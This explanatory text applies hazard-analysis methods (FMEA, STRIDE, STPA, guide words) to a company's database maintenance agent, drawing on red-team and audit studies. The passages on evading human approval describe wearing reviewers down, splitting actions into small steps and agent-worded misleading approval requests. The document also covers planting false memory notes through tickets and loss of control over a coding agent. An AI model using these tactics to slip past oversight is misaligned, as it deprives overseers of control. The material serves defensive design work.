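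Much of the first version of Microsoft's taxonomy was based on predictions. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that twelve months of red-team attacks on deployed agents confirmed some predictions, falsified others and revealed failure modes that nobody had expected. Microsoft added seven modes to the taxonomy, including abuse of MCP tools and gradual contamination of a session's context. The announcement doesn't identify the failed predictions, which would help other teams judge how far to trust a list of predicted failure modes.

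The red team succeeded most consistently at getting past human approval. It sometimes wore reviewers down with requests, and sometimes split an action into steps that each looked too small to need review, although the combined result did need it. The maintenance agent is vulnerable to split actions because the engineer sees each write separately and never sees how many rows a run has changed in total, so the team adds this weakness to its hazard analysis. Microsoft also warns about approval requests that the agent words itself, since a misleading description can hide what a command does. The team leaves this failure mode out because the engineer reads the actual command, and it records that reason.

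### Inspecting the design and the code

Catalogues describe other people's systems, so the team also has to examine its own. It can follow Zhang, Li and colleagues, who audited OpenClaw by drawing a diagram of how data moves through the runtime and marking the places where the runtime turns input it doesn't control into a privileged action. At each place they asked what data an attacker could control, what powerful operation follows, and which component stands between the two.

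The answers led to five categories of weakness: prompt handling, the execution of tools and add-ons, permission and isolation, network communication, and authentication and authorisation. Zhang, Li and colleagues then wrote 47 search rules for one scanner and 30 for the other. Their study covered 446 of 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between the end of January and mid-May 2026. Of the 446, 12 were critical and 134 were high in severity. The most common class, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, where someone gets around a check on what they may do.

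The three questions can also be applied to a design before any code exists. Suppose the database server returns an error and the runtime copies the error message into a comment on the ticket. The message comes from outside the runtime, the privileged operation is posting to the tracker, and nothing checks the message before it is posted. If it contains the database password, everyone with access to the ticket can now read it. The team adds the row "publishes a credential in a comment".

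Zhang, Li and colleagues also point out that every stage of a local agent such as OpenClaw, from the code that builds the prompt to the permission check, runs with the full privileges of the user who started it. No internal barrier would contain a fault in one stage. They describe this as a property of the design and did not measure its effects, but it matters for FMEA because the analyst fills in each row assuming that the rest of the runtime works. That assumption fails if a fault in the code that reads the model's replies can also alter the approval record. The maintenance agent is better separated in two respects, because its commands run in a container and the database credential is kept in a separate tool server. But the loop, the approval step and the code that writes to memory might all share one process, and the team should find out whether they do.

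Automated inspection creates a lot of work. On OpenClaw's live code, about 16,400 files, each scanner with the new rules reported around 3,500 possible weaknesses. A reviewer checked 25 from each scanner and found that three of each 25 were real. The sample was small and had only one reviewer, but at a similar rate a team would spend most of its time on false alarms. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest starting with the narrow rules, which produced all six real findings.

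Inspection is weakest where the code does what its developers intended but the intention was wrong. For example, a list of forbidden items with one missing looks the same as a complete list. Even with the new rules, the scanners detected only 37.5% and 50% of the advisories about incomplete lists. The maintenance agent's approval rule has the same defect, because it lets the "run query" tool through. To find the defect, a reviewer has to compare the rule with the list of tools the server actually offers and a statement of what the rule is for, since the omission isn't visible in the rule itself.

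The audit also required the source code, which a company that rents a hosted runtime may not get. Such a company can still ask the three questions about the supplier's documentation, but it will have to take more on trust.

### Threat modelling and the attacker

Zhang, Li and colleagues took their categories from STRIDE, a method that Microsoft published for finding security threats. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat. The analyst marks the trust boundaries in a system, the points where data passes between parts that should not trust each other fully, and considers all six at each one. For the maintenance agent, one pass could produce these rows:

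| Threat | Meaning | Possible failure mode of the runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | Accepts an approval from an account that does not belong to the on-call engineer |
| Tampering | Changing data or instructions without permission | Presents text from a customer's ticket to the model as if it were an instruction from the company |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | Logs every approval under one shared account |
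| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | Posts one customer's records on another customer's ticket |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Lets one oversized ticket occupy the agent for the full two hours |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one should not have | Uses its access to all tables to answer a customer's request for someone else's data |

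The OpenClaw audit left out repudiation, which concerns the log, and most denial of service, which is visible only when the software runs. Both exclusions make sense for a search of source code, but a team preparing a release should check for both threats, since it will depend on the log and can test a running system.

STRIDE finds problems that the FMEA session missed because it prompts the team to consider deliberate attacks. For the same reason, it is poor at finding accidents. A team that used only STRIDE could easily overlook the duplicate write, which involved no attacker. STRIDE also relies on the diagram. If the team forgets to draw the flow of text from the memory file into later runs, it will not examine that boundary.

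Occurrence scores are a problem for attacks because they assume that the future will resemble the past. That assumption is reasonable for a slow network, since a team's failure to prepare for timeouts doesn't make them more frequent. But attackers choose when to act, repeat whatever worked and try something else when a control blocks them. A type of attack can go unseen for a year and then become common within days of somebody finding an easy way to do it. For example, records from before OpenClaw's launch in January 2026 could not have supplied rates for the problems that followed. According to Microsoft, more than 1,800 installations were leaking keys and credentials within a week of the launch, and OpenClaw's marketplace turned out to contain 336 malicious add-ons.

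The malicious package in the company's FMEA table shows why occurrence can be hard to estimate. The team scored it 3, based on how often the model misspells a package name. That rate may well be fairly steady, but a misspelled name leads to a harmful package only if somebody has put one there, and that can change overnight without any change in the agent.

Splitting such rows by cause works better. The accidental cause keeps its occurrence score. For the deliberate cause, the team leaves the score blank, assumes that someone will try, and records who could try, what access they would need and which control would stop them. For example, the false note in memory becomes one row for the model recording a customer's guess as fact and another for a customer writing a ticket to plant a false note. The customer needs to succeed only once, because the runtime loads the note again in every later run.

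A team that assumes every attack will happen can still roughly rank attacks by the access an attacker needs. Any customer can write a ticket, so attacks through ticket text come first. An attack that requires an administrator's login to the database server can wait, since a person with that login could delete the records without involving the agent. These rankings are still judgements, and a security specialist should make them with the team, but they avoid multiplying a severity by an invented frequency.

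### Deployments with several agents

The maintenance agent works alone, but it may not do so for long. Suppose the company gets tired of interrupting its engineers and assigns a second agent to approve small database changes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection. They consider systems in which one organisation controls every agent, and describe six failure modes:

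- One agent's unreliable output spreads through the others.
- Agents misunderstand each other, lose information or get stuck in a conversational loop.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, which they call monoculture collapse.
- Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or is trying to do.
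- Each agent pursues a sensible goal of its own, and the combined result is bad.

Monoculture collapse is the most worrying failure mode in the company's plan. If the approving agent uses the same model as the agent that writes the commands, it may misread a ticket in the same way and approve the mistake. The company would have replaced an engineer who sometimes doesn't read carefully with a check that can fail on the same tickets the first agent misreads.

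Reid and colleagues recommend testing for such failures in stages, starting with simulations and only gradually exposing the system to real consequences. They also advise comparing different kinds of evidence, including observations of the system and red-team attacks, because no single test of a language model is reliable enough. The 2025 report covers only identifying failures and analysing their likelihood. It leaves the organisation to assess severity, because that depends on how the system is used.

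A follow-up paper, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes four things that people tend to confuse. A risk factor is a condition that makes a failure more likely, here the use of one model for both agents. A mechanism is the way that condition leads to a failure, here that both agents read "inactive for a year" as "created more than a year ago". The failure mode is that the approving agent allows a deletion that includes active customers. The consequence is that those customers lose their accounts.

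An FMEA table has a single column for causes. A team would probably write "both agents misread the ticket" there and look for a clearer way to word tickets. If the risk factor has its own column, the team can also see that it could use a different model for approval, or replace the model with a fixed rule. The 2026 framework places prevention controls before the failure and recovery controls between the failure and its consequences. It also includes assurance activities, which test whether those controls work, and foundational controls such as logs and agent identities, on which the others depend. Combining lists takes some care, because the 2025 report defines a failure mode as the mechanism by which a system fails, while the 2026 framework treats failure modes and mechanisms as separate.

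The 2026 framework also sorts deployments by who governs the agents: a single organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or nobody in particular. With each step, the deploying company can apply fewer of the useful controls itself. The software company governs its own agents but has no authority over any agents its customers might use to file tickets.

How much of this a team needs today is debatable. Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry and found that few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another as of mid-2026. The main exception was coding agents that start helpers for parts of a task. Agents can still interact by accident through shared documents, calendars or code. For the maintenance agent, as first designed, this adds one row, "proposes a change based on code that another agent has since rewritten". The team should record the other modes as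 inapplicable while the agent works alone. Both reports synthesise existing research and expert judgement, and neither measures how often these failures happen in practice.

### When to stop searching

The list of failure modes will never be complete, so a team needs a stopping rule it can meet in a reasonable time. Microsoft's red team had far more people and experience than the software company has, and it still had to add seven modes after a year.

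A practical rule has two conditions. The first, coverage, is met when the team has considered each function against the types of failure used in FMEA, each trust boundary against the six STRIDE threats, and each entry in at least one catalogue against its own system. Microsoft suggests three questions for every entry: whether it can occur here, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. If an entry can't occur, the team writes down why. "Unlikely" is not a good enough reason, but "the agent works alone" is, because anyone can check it and the team will know which rows to reopen if a second agent is added.

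The second condition is that a fresh search finds nothing that would change the design. Someone who did not take part in the analysis, preferably from a different profession, works through what the runtime would do with each of a few old tickets, step by step. If this person finds a failure that calls for a new control, the team adds the control and asks someone else to repeat the exercise. If the only findings are rewordings of existing rows or failures that existing controls handle, the team can stop.

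For example, a support manager who reviews ten tickets might notice that customers often paste passwords into them, and that the agent would copy those passwords into its notes. The engineers would not have thought of this because none of them reads tickets all day. Since this failure mode needs a new control, the team keeps looking for others.

The rule is a sensible limit on effort, but satisfying it does not prove that the remaining failures are minor, because two reviewers can miss the same serious failure. The company can reduce this risk by requiring more searches where mistakes are permanent. For the function that edits code, one search without a new finding can be enough, because the company can discard a bad branch. For the function that writes to the production database, it can require two such searches in a row, by different people.

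## How are hazards found when no single component fails?

Suppose the maintenance agent gets a ticket to delete trial accounts that nobody has used for a year. The model writes a command that deletes every trial account without a login in the past twelve months. The engineer runs the condition as a query, sees 300 abandoned accounts and approves the command at 2:00 pm. The tool server is busy with a long report, so the command waits. Meanwhile, another team imports 2,000 trial accounts from a newly acquired company. At 2:25 pm the tool server runs the command. Nobody has logged in to the imported accounts yet, so they match the condition, and the server deletes 2,300 accounts instead of 300.

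No part failed. The model wrote a correct command, the engineer checked it properly, the approval step held it until she approved, and the import added the right customers. The tool server also ran each approved change exactly once, which was its requirement in the FMEA. A team that looks only for ways each part can miss its requirement would not list this accident.

In their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson and Thomas (2018) trace the gap to the old engineering habit of dividing a system into parts, analysing each part and adding up the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and do not influence each other through feedback or other indirect routes. In the example, the import and the deletion influence each other through the database, although neither refers to the other.

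Their best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also normally gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. In a less serious case, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On Washington state's car ferries, the motion of the ferry triggered the device as designed, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks had removed the cars.

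STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. The team identifies the limits the system must stay within, who or what enforces them, and how a command could break them. The method has four steps.

### Losses and hazards

The team first chooses the losses it wants to prevent. For the maintenance agent, these are customers losing data, customers losing service, and outsiders obtaining confidential information.

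The analysis also uses a wider system boundary than the FMEA, for which the team left out the model, the database and the engineer. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers can at least partly control. Customers are still outside the boundary, but the other three are now inside it because the company selects the model, runs the database and decides what the engineer sees.

Next come the hazards, which STPA words as states of the whole system. A hazard should not name a component or a cause, so "the approval rule misses a tool" does not qualify. Nor should it contain the word "unsafe", which only restates the problem. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than seven to ten hazards, and the maintenance agent needs three:

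- **Wrong data:** production records differ from what the company and its customers intend.
- **Exposed data:** people can read records that they have no right to see.
- **Unavailable database:** the production database cannot serve customers.

The team derives a constraint from each hazard by stating the condition that would prevent it. For wrong data, the constraint is that only intended changes may reach production records. If an unintended change does reach them, a second constraint requires the company to detect it and restore the records before customers suffer a loss. The nightly backup satisfies this second constraint poorly, because restoring it also erases everything customers did that day.

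### The control structure

In the second step, the team draws the system as a set of controllers. A controller gives commands to a process and gets feedback from it. It also has beliefs about the state of the process, which STPA calls a process model, and some way of deciding what to do. The same terms apply to software and to people.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
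| Employee who assigns the ticket | The agent's run | Start, stop | Ticket comments, final message |
| On-call engineer | Writes to the production database | Approve, reject | Text of the command, the ticket, results of her own queries |
| Model | Tools, through the runtime | Propose a command | Tool results |
| Runtime and tool server | Production database | Run a change | Number of rows changed, errors |
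| Import and clean-up jobs | Production database | Add, change or delete records | Their own results |

A command's presence in this table means only that it can be given. The control structure shows that the engineer can reject a write, but it does not show whether she will do so in time or whether the tool server will comply.

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure can be enough to reveal a flaw, and this structure has two. The engineer gets no feedback between her approval and the moment the command runs, and the tool server changes the same database as the import and clean-up jobs, with nothing to coordinate their changes. At 2:00 pm, the engineer correctly believed that the command would delete 300 abandoned accounts, but by 2:25 her belief was out of date. The tool server stored only that someone had approved the command, so it had no record of the accounts' state.

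### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The context matters because a command that was always dangerous would have no place in the design. The team goes through every command in the control structure and considers four types: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the command to change the production database, this produces:

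| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The tool server does not run an approved correction while customers' retention periods are too short | Wrong data |
| Given | The tool server runs a change that matches accounts outside the ticket | Wrong data |
| Wrong time | The tool server runs an approved deletion after another job has added accounts that match it | Wrong data |
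| Wrong order | The tool server deletes accounts before it has copied their invoices to the archive | Wrong data |
| Stopped too soon | The tool server stops a change in batches when half of the accounts still follow the old rule | Wrong data |
| Continued too long | The tool server keeps the accounts table locked while customers are trying to log in | Unavailable database |

Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context has to be a fact about the world, so "when the engineer wrongly thinks the accounts are abandoned" would not qualify. Her belief is a possible cause and belongs in the fourth step.

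The first row is easy to overlook because teams worried about an agent's writes tend to think of ways to block them. Blocking a correction can also destroy data, because the nightly clean-up job deletes files whose retention period has passed. The last two rows apply only to commands that take time, since a single short write either happens or does not.

For commands with a quantity or a direction, Leveson and Thomas also have the analyst consider whether the quantity could be too large or too small, or the direction wrong. For example, the agent might lengthen a retention period that the ticket asked it to shorten. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. The categories are complete, but a team can still fail to think of a context, and no checklist would have included an import from a newly acquired company.

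The team also lists unsafe control actions even when an existing safeguard should stop them, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard does not work or does not fit the situation.

### Loss scenarios and the constraint

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. John Thomas later organized this step around four questions, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets out and applies. Each question concerns a problem at a different point between the controller and the process, and each leads to a different scenario for the late deletion.

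The controller may have correct feedback and still decide wrongly. The engineer knows about the afternoon's import, but she approves the write because nobody has told her that it can wait in a queue after approval.

The feedback may be wrong or out of date. For example, she sees 300 accounts, but the number changes before the command runs. Carlucci and colleagues list this cause as stale feedback.

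The controller may give the right command but have no effect. The engineer hears about the import at 2:10 pm and withdraws her approval, but the runtime has already passed on the approved command, and the tool server cannot receive a cancellation.

The process may also receive the command but respond unexpectedly. For example, the deletion removes the right 300 accounts, but a database rule a developer added that week also deletes every shared project those accounts had created.

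The stale feedback caused the accident and leads to this constraint: *the tool server may run an approved change only if it would affect exactly the records the engineer reviewed, and their contents have not changed.* To enforce it, the runtime could store a list of the matching records, with a version number for each, when she reviews the command. The tool server would compare this list with the current data and make the change in one indivisible operation, so that nothing could alter the data between the comparison and the write. At 2:25 pm, it would find 2,300 matching records instead of 300, reject the change, and return the request to the engineer.

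Two simpler fixes are weaker. An approval that expires after ten minutes would have stopped this deletion, but not a deletion where the import finished in five minutes. A command that lists the 300 accounts would have spared the imported customers, but would still have deleted a customer who logged in again at 2:10 pm.

The constraint could also make the tool server refuse every write when records change often, because some record will nearly always have changed. Even the urgent correction in the first row of the table could be refused. The team might therefore let a deletion proceed if the list has only become shorter, since the accounts that dropped out are no longer in danger. It would also compare only the fields that matter to the decision.

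### From hazards to new controllers

The maintenance agent has an approval step to analyse, but many AI applications have almost no controls, which leaves little to examine in the middle steps of STPA. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes using the hazards to design the missing controls, then applying the rest of STPA to the result.

Hong and colleagues' example is a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. It takes a request, fetches trail data from an outside service and writes an answer, with few safeguards beyond its instructions and those built into ChatGPT. Using a language model to draft the lists, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One was that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

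For each hazard, they looked for controllers that would prevent it, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or reduce the loss. This gave 10 to 15 ideas per hazard, some impractical. They developed controllers for three hazards: poor personalisation, no monitoring of the system, and no way for users to withdraw consent.

The second pass revealed more than the first. The analysts had proposed a dashboard to address the lack of monitoring, but when they examined how its use could go wrong, they found that nothing in the design ensured that an operator would look at it, notice a problem or keep paying attention after many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for eliminating false alerts, and a person who checks in with the operator every month. They also found that data scientists could give the command to switch to a new model version too early, because they trusted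 it without checking how it works with the outside service, or too late, because they had more data than they could interpret.

The example shows that the procedure generates ideas, but Hong and colleagues present a position paper and did not test whether the resulting assistant was safer. Their list also departs from the handbook's rules. It has fifty hazards, several times the recommended maximum, and one of them, "lacks a centralized dashboard", describes a missing solution, which steers the team towards building a dashboard before it considers alternatives. The second pass is the part worth copying for a runtime, because the software company's record comparison is also a new controller. The team found its main weakness, the blocked correction, by considering what happens when the tool server does not run a change.

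### Loss of control over a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent that an AI company uses internally, which is a system much closer to the maintenance agent. They studied whether the company could lose control of the agent, which they define as no longer being able to constrain, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The company is generic, and they reconstructed its safeguards from regulation, research and AI developers' public documents.

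The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team that oversees the agent, software engineers who give it tasks, and the agent itself, which changes the company's code. The analysis starts from six losses and eight hazards. The paper works through one hazard in detail, in which the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do or how independently it acts. This can happen even when no component fails. If the company switches to a more capable model overnight, every monitor continues to work as before, but the monitors were set up for the previous model.

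Carlucci and colleagues derived three constraints from this hazard. The safeguards must always be adequate for the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they are not, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate, repair the harm, and validate the safeguards against the capabilities the model showed before switching it back on.

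One unsafe control action that leads to this hazard is stopping the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. In one scenario, the safety team sees the problem but its decision has to pass through a slow procedure. In another, the warning waits in a queue. The description of the generic company allows about 30 minutes between the end of an interaction and human review. Even if every reviewer meets that target, the harmful code could be in use by then. Stopping the agent can also do damage, for instance if it has deleted the old version of something and not yet written the new one. The same damage can occur whenever the maintenance agent reaches its two-hour limit.

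The main constraint, as written, is more a goal than something a team could test, because nobody can measure a model's "actual capabilities" at all times. Another constraint says that if the agent works faster than the people overseeing it can detect a problem and intervene, the system must slow it down or hold back its output. This one is easier to use because a company can measure both how fast the agent works and how long people take to respond.

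The study used two other methods alongside STPA. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to find harm that builds up from ordinary variation in how people and systems work. Using FRAM, the study found, for example, that permission exceptions accumulate while monitoring rules that never fire disappear, and that reviewers who read the agent's explanation first tend to confirm its intention instead of checking the code. STPA can include such drift as a cause, but a control structure shows the design at one moment, so it is less useful for noticing drift. The study applied the other method to published governance arrangements and found a named authority who could expand a model's use early, but none who could reduce it.

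Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice, and they chose not to rank them. They used a language model to draft the loss scenarios. Other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure from the same documents.

### Guide words

HAZOP, the guide-word method from the chemical industry, also lets a team find problems without starting from a broken part. For the flow in a pipe, the guide word "reverse" means that the liquid runs backwards, and the team looks for the causes and consequences of that deviation. For the approval that passes from the engineer to the tool server, "no" means that the approval never arrives, "more" means that one approval covers several commands, and "late" means that the approval arrives late, as in the accident at the start of this section.

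HAZOP depends on someone having stated what each step should do. Carlucci and colleagues rejected it partly because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose. That objection applies to a model's reasoning but hardly to an approval step, which has a clear purpose.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose applying guide words to a safety case rather than a process. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They are concerned that a safety case can look convincing even if the person who has to act on it does not understand it. For each claim, assumption and piece of evidence in the case, they propose going through six guide words: no, partial, wrong level, deferred, assumed and as-if.

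For the claim "an engineer approves every write to the production database", the words could prompt questions like these:

| Guide word | Possible question about the claim |
|---|---|
| No | Can a write reach the database with no approval? |
| Partial | Does the approval cover only some of the tools that can write? |
| Wrong level | Does she approve the text of the command when the danger lies in its effect? |
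| Deferred | How long can a write wait after she has approved it? |
| Assumed | What evidence is there that she reads each request? |
| As-if | Does the tool server treat an old approval as if it were new? |

Barrett and colleagues worked out the idea for a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write product software. In one of their tests, the decision-maker has 90 minutes to search the system description for unrecorded objections, using the guide words but no automated help. To pass, the decision-maker must find at least two that a specialist judges new and credible. Gaps in understanding go into a register, with a note on whether the decision depends on them. No one has taken these tests yet, so it is still unknown whether guide words expose poor understanding. But the exercise takes little time, and the guide words "deferred" and "as-if" both lead quickly to the problem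 of the stale approval.

### FMEA and STPA compared

Sources disagree about how much effort STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas, who helped to develop and spread it, write that it took much less time and money than traditional methods in the comparisons they know of, and refer readers to workshop presentations for evidence. Hong and colleagues call it labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and report that their own analysis soon became unmanageable without software support. Part of the difference is that Hong and colleagues deliberately considered far more stakeholders and minor losses than usual. But even a small control structure can create a lot of work. In the study of the coding agent, seven commands led to 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 loss scenarios, which had to be condensed into some 30 general types before they were usable. The work in an FMEA grows more predictably, with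 the number of functions and the ways each can fail.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. Their handbook describes the comparisons too briefly for a reader to judge this claim, and none of them involved agent runtimes. Carlucci and colleagues chose STPA over FMEA because of how the two methods work, without trying both on the coding agent.

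An FMEA would have found the late deletion if the team had worded the function as "run each approved change on the records that the engineer reviewed". Nothing in FMEA prompts that wording, whereas STPA makes the team consider timing and context for every command. FMEA can also find hazards that STPA may miss. STPA's control structure leaves out detail on purpose, so an analyst who draws a single arrow from the engineer to the database could easily miss that a software update can rename a tool and so bypass the approval rule. An FMEA that examines each part of the approval step is more likely to find this.

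FMEA produces a prioritized list of failures with their existing controls, even if the scores used to rank them are flawed. STPA produces constraints, each traceable to the loss it should prevent, but does not estimate how often anything will happen. A team can rank STPA's results by the severity of the losses, which avoids guessing frequencies for an agent that has never run but doesn't help the team prioritize between two ways of losing the same data.

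A team should use both STPA and FMEA where an action is hard to reverse and several people or programs can affect its outcome. For the maintenance agent, that means writes to the production database. STPA should come first, while the design is easy to change, because it may show that the runtime needs a new part, which the team can then examine with FMEA. The record comparison, for example, could fail by skipping a table, storing the list before the query has finished, or allowing the write when the comparison returns an error. FMEA alone is enough for edits to a code branch, which the company can discard.

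## How does an identified failure become a design requirement?

The software company now has a table row about duplicate writes and a constraint about outdated approvals, but neither protects customers yet. The team still has to turn each finding into a condition that software can check, put the check in the runtime where the model cannot bypass it, and make someone responsible for keeping it there.

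### From a finding to a requirement that can fail a build

A testable requirement for the duplicate write is "if the tool server receives a write whose identifier it has already saved, it changes no rows and returns the first result". A developer can test this by sending the same write twice and counting the changed rows. The company can run the test in every build, the automated process that assembles and checks a new version of the runtime, and the build fails if the second write changes a row. Adding "the agent should be careful with writes" to the model's instructions would not give developers anything to test, because no log entry could prove that the agent had been careless.

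Vague rules are common in research on agents too. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without explaining what is unsafe. Only 9% had rules that a reader could check against the agent's actions, such as one telling an airline agent not to help if the customer has already flown part of the trip. Benchmarks reflect what researchers pay attention to, and companies' practice may differ, but a team that borrows its rules from benchmarks will mostly find goals rather than rules it can check.

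Between the loss and the test there are several links, and the team records all of them for each finding:

| Link | Repeated write | Outdated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Customers lose archived files | Customers lose their accounts |
| Hazard | Production records differ from what the company and its customers intend | The same |
| Finding | The tool server runs one approved change twice | The tool server runs an approved deletion after another job has added matching accounts |
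| Constraint | One approved change may take effect only once | An approved change may affect only the records the engineer reviewed |
| Requirement | The server refuses a write whose identifier it has already saved | The server refuses a write if the command or the reviewed records have changed since approval |
| Enforcement point | Tool server, inside the database transaction | Tool server, inside the database transaction |
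| Test | Drop the reply to a write, send it again, count the changed rows | Approve a deletion, import matching accounts, count the deleted rows |
| Owner | Lead developer of the tool server | Database administrator |

The constraint describes what must be true of the whole system. The requirement assigns it to one component and is worded so that it can be tested. The owner is a named person who repairs the check when its test fails and reviews it when the database or tools change.

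The record also lets developers trace a requirement back to its reason. A developer who finds that the record comparison slows down every write can trace it back to the accounts it protects before removing it. Carlucci and colleagues expected that monitoring rules that never fire would disappear over time, and a rule with no recorded reason is the easiest to delete.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a working version of such a chain. They applied STPA to their own tool, which uses language models to draft hazard analyses and is not an agent runtime. One hazard was that someone might email a report that still contained errors. The resulting constraint became an export gate that blocks PDFs and emails until the tool's automatic checks find no errors. A machine-readable map links each of the tool's 29 principles to the file and code that enforce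 it.

The map shows where the code enforces a constraint, but not whether the enforcement is good enough. For example, an engineer can override the export gate by entering any text as a reason, which the tool saves. The tool also always writes a plain-text version of the report for engineers to correct, and nothing prevents someone from forwarding that version. The software company's record therefore needs a test and an owner as well as a location in the code.

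### The order of preference among controls

Safety engineers traditionally try first to remove a hazard, then to prevent it by design, then to detect it and stop it in time. Warnings and instructions come last. The order depends on how much has to go right at the dangerous moment. If the agent has no permission to delete accounts, nothing has to work for the accounts to be safe. A check in code has to run and be correct. An alarm also needs a response before the damage is permanent, and an instruction works only if the model or the engineer follows it every time.

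For the production database, the company could remove the agent's write access and have it propose scripts that engineers run themselves. The company could also keep the access but replace the general "run query" tool with narrow tools, such as one that only changes retention periods. It could have the server cancel any change that touches more rows than expected. Or it could tell the model to check its commands twice. Teams often stop at this last option, probably because it takes almost no effort.

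In an engineering post, Anthropic similarly distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and using sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing traffic to limit what it can do. Anthropic reports that it put most of its effort into these limits, and that many of its most surprising security failures happened there. A control near the top of the order can still fail, so it needs testing like any other.

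A developer's open grading scheme, *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* by georgebuilds, offers a way to judge how firmly a runtime enforces a limit. It gives each limit a strength from 0 to 4:

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | No limit on memory use |
| 1 | Cooperative: the agent's process can ignore the limit | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Enforced by software outside the process | A filter on tool calls |
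| 3 | Enforced by the core of the operating system, and irreversible once applied | A block on certain system calls |
| 4 | Structural: the thing to attack is absent | A password that never enters the sandbox |

Each of seven layers gets its own grade: isolation of the computation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logs. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely someone can set each limit. Scoring the layers separately makes it possible to see weaknesses that the word "sandboxed" hides. For example, the hosted sandbox E2B scores 4 for isolation, because its agents run in small virtual machines, but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secret stored in the sandbox.

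The maintenance agent would also score unevenly. It deserves a 4 for credentials because its database password stays in the tool server, outside the container. But the agent can use the password through the server to change any table. Hiding a credential doesn't limit what the agent does with it, so the company also needs a good score for control of actions.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, explains how the taxonomy combines layers. Protection against data theft requires a score of at least 2 for files, network and credentials. The maintenance agent's container has open network access, so it would fail this requirement no matter how well the company isolated it. The piece also points out that the taxonomy lacks a layer for what happens after containment fails, and that the score for logs doesn't reflect how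 quickly a person learns of a problem.

The scores may be unreliable because nearly all come from product documentation rather than tests, and georgebuilds marks the first version as pending community review. The advice to combine products and take the higher score in each layer also assumes that both products cover the same actions. That assumption can fail. For example, the Codex sandbox does not apply to tools from MCP servers.

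### The repeated write

The team should first try to remove the hazard of the repeated write. The original command subtracted 30 days from each retention period, so running it twice subtracted 60. If the command instead sets each period to a specific number of days, running it again normally changes nothing. The team should prefer such commands, but they do not remove the hazard in every case. If a customer extends her retention period between the two runs, the second run undoes her change. And a command that adds an invoice will add two if it runs twice.

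The team therefore also uses the identifier from the FMEA, which depends on the ticket number and the text of the command, to prevent repeats by design. The tool server now refuses any production write without an identifier. The database accepts the agent's changes only through this server, since a second route would bypass the check.

Two problems with this design remained after the FMEA. The first was that the model might reword a command after a timeout, which would give the command a new identifier. The runtime therefore handles timeouts itself. It resends the original command with the original identifier until the server responds, and holds all other writes on that ticket in the meantime. The model doesn't need to determine whether the first attempt worked. The second problem was that a ticket might need the same change twice. In that case the engineer, but not the model, can issue a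 new identifier after seeing the first result.

One test drops the reply to a write and sends the write again. Another sends two copies of a write at the same moment. If the server looks up the identifier for both copies before saving it for either, it would run both, and the first test would not reveal this.

### The outdated approval

An approval in the first design was a "yes" attached to a request, whereas it now applies only to one exact action on one state of the database. The record comparison that the team designed after the late deletion checks the state of the database, and the tool server now also checks that the command is the one the engineer approved. If the command or the data has changed, the approval lapses and the engineer has to review the request again. An approval also expires once the server has used it, so it cannot authorize a later deletion.

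The company cannot eliminate this hazard, because other jobs use the same database and some time always passes between a review and a write. It can reduce the harm by having the agent deactivate accounts instead of deleting them, and then deleting them only after 30 days. A simpler check would cancel the transaction if the number of deleted rows differs from the number the engineer saw. This check would have caught the deletion of 2,300 rows instead of 300, but it would miss a case where one account replaces another on the list, because the total stays the same.

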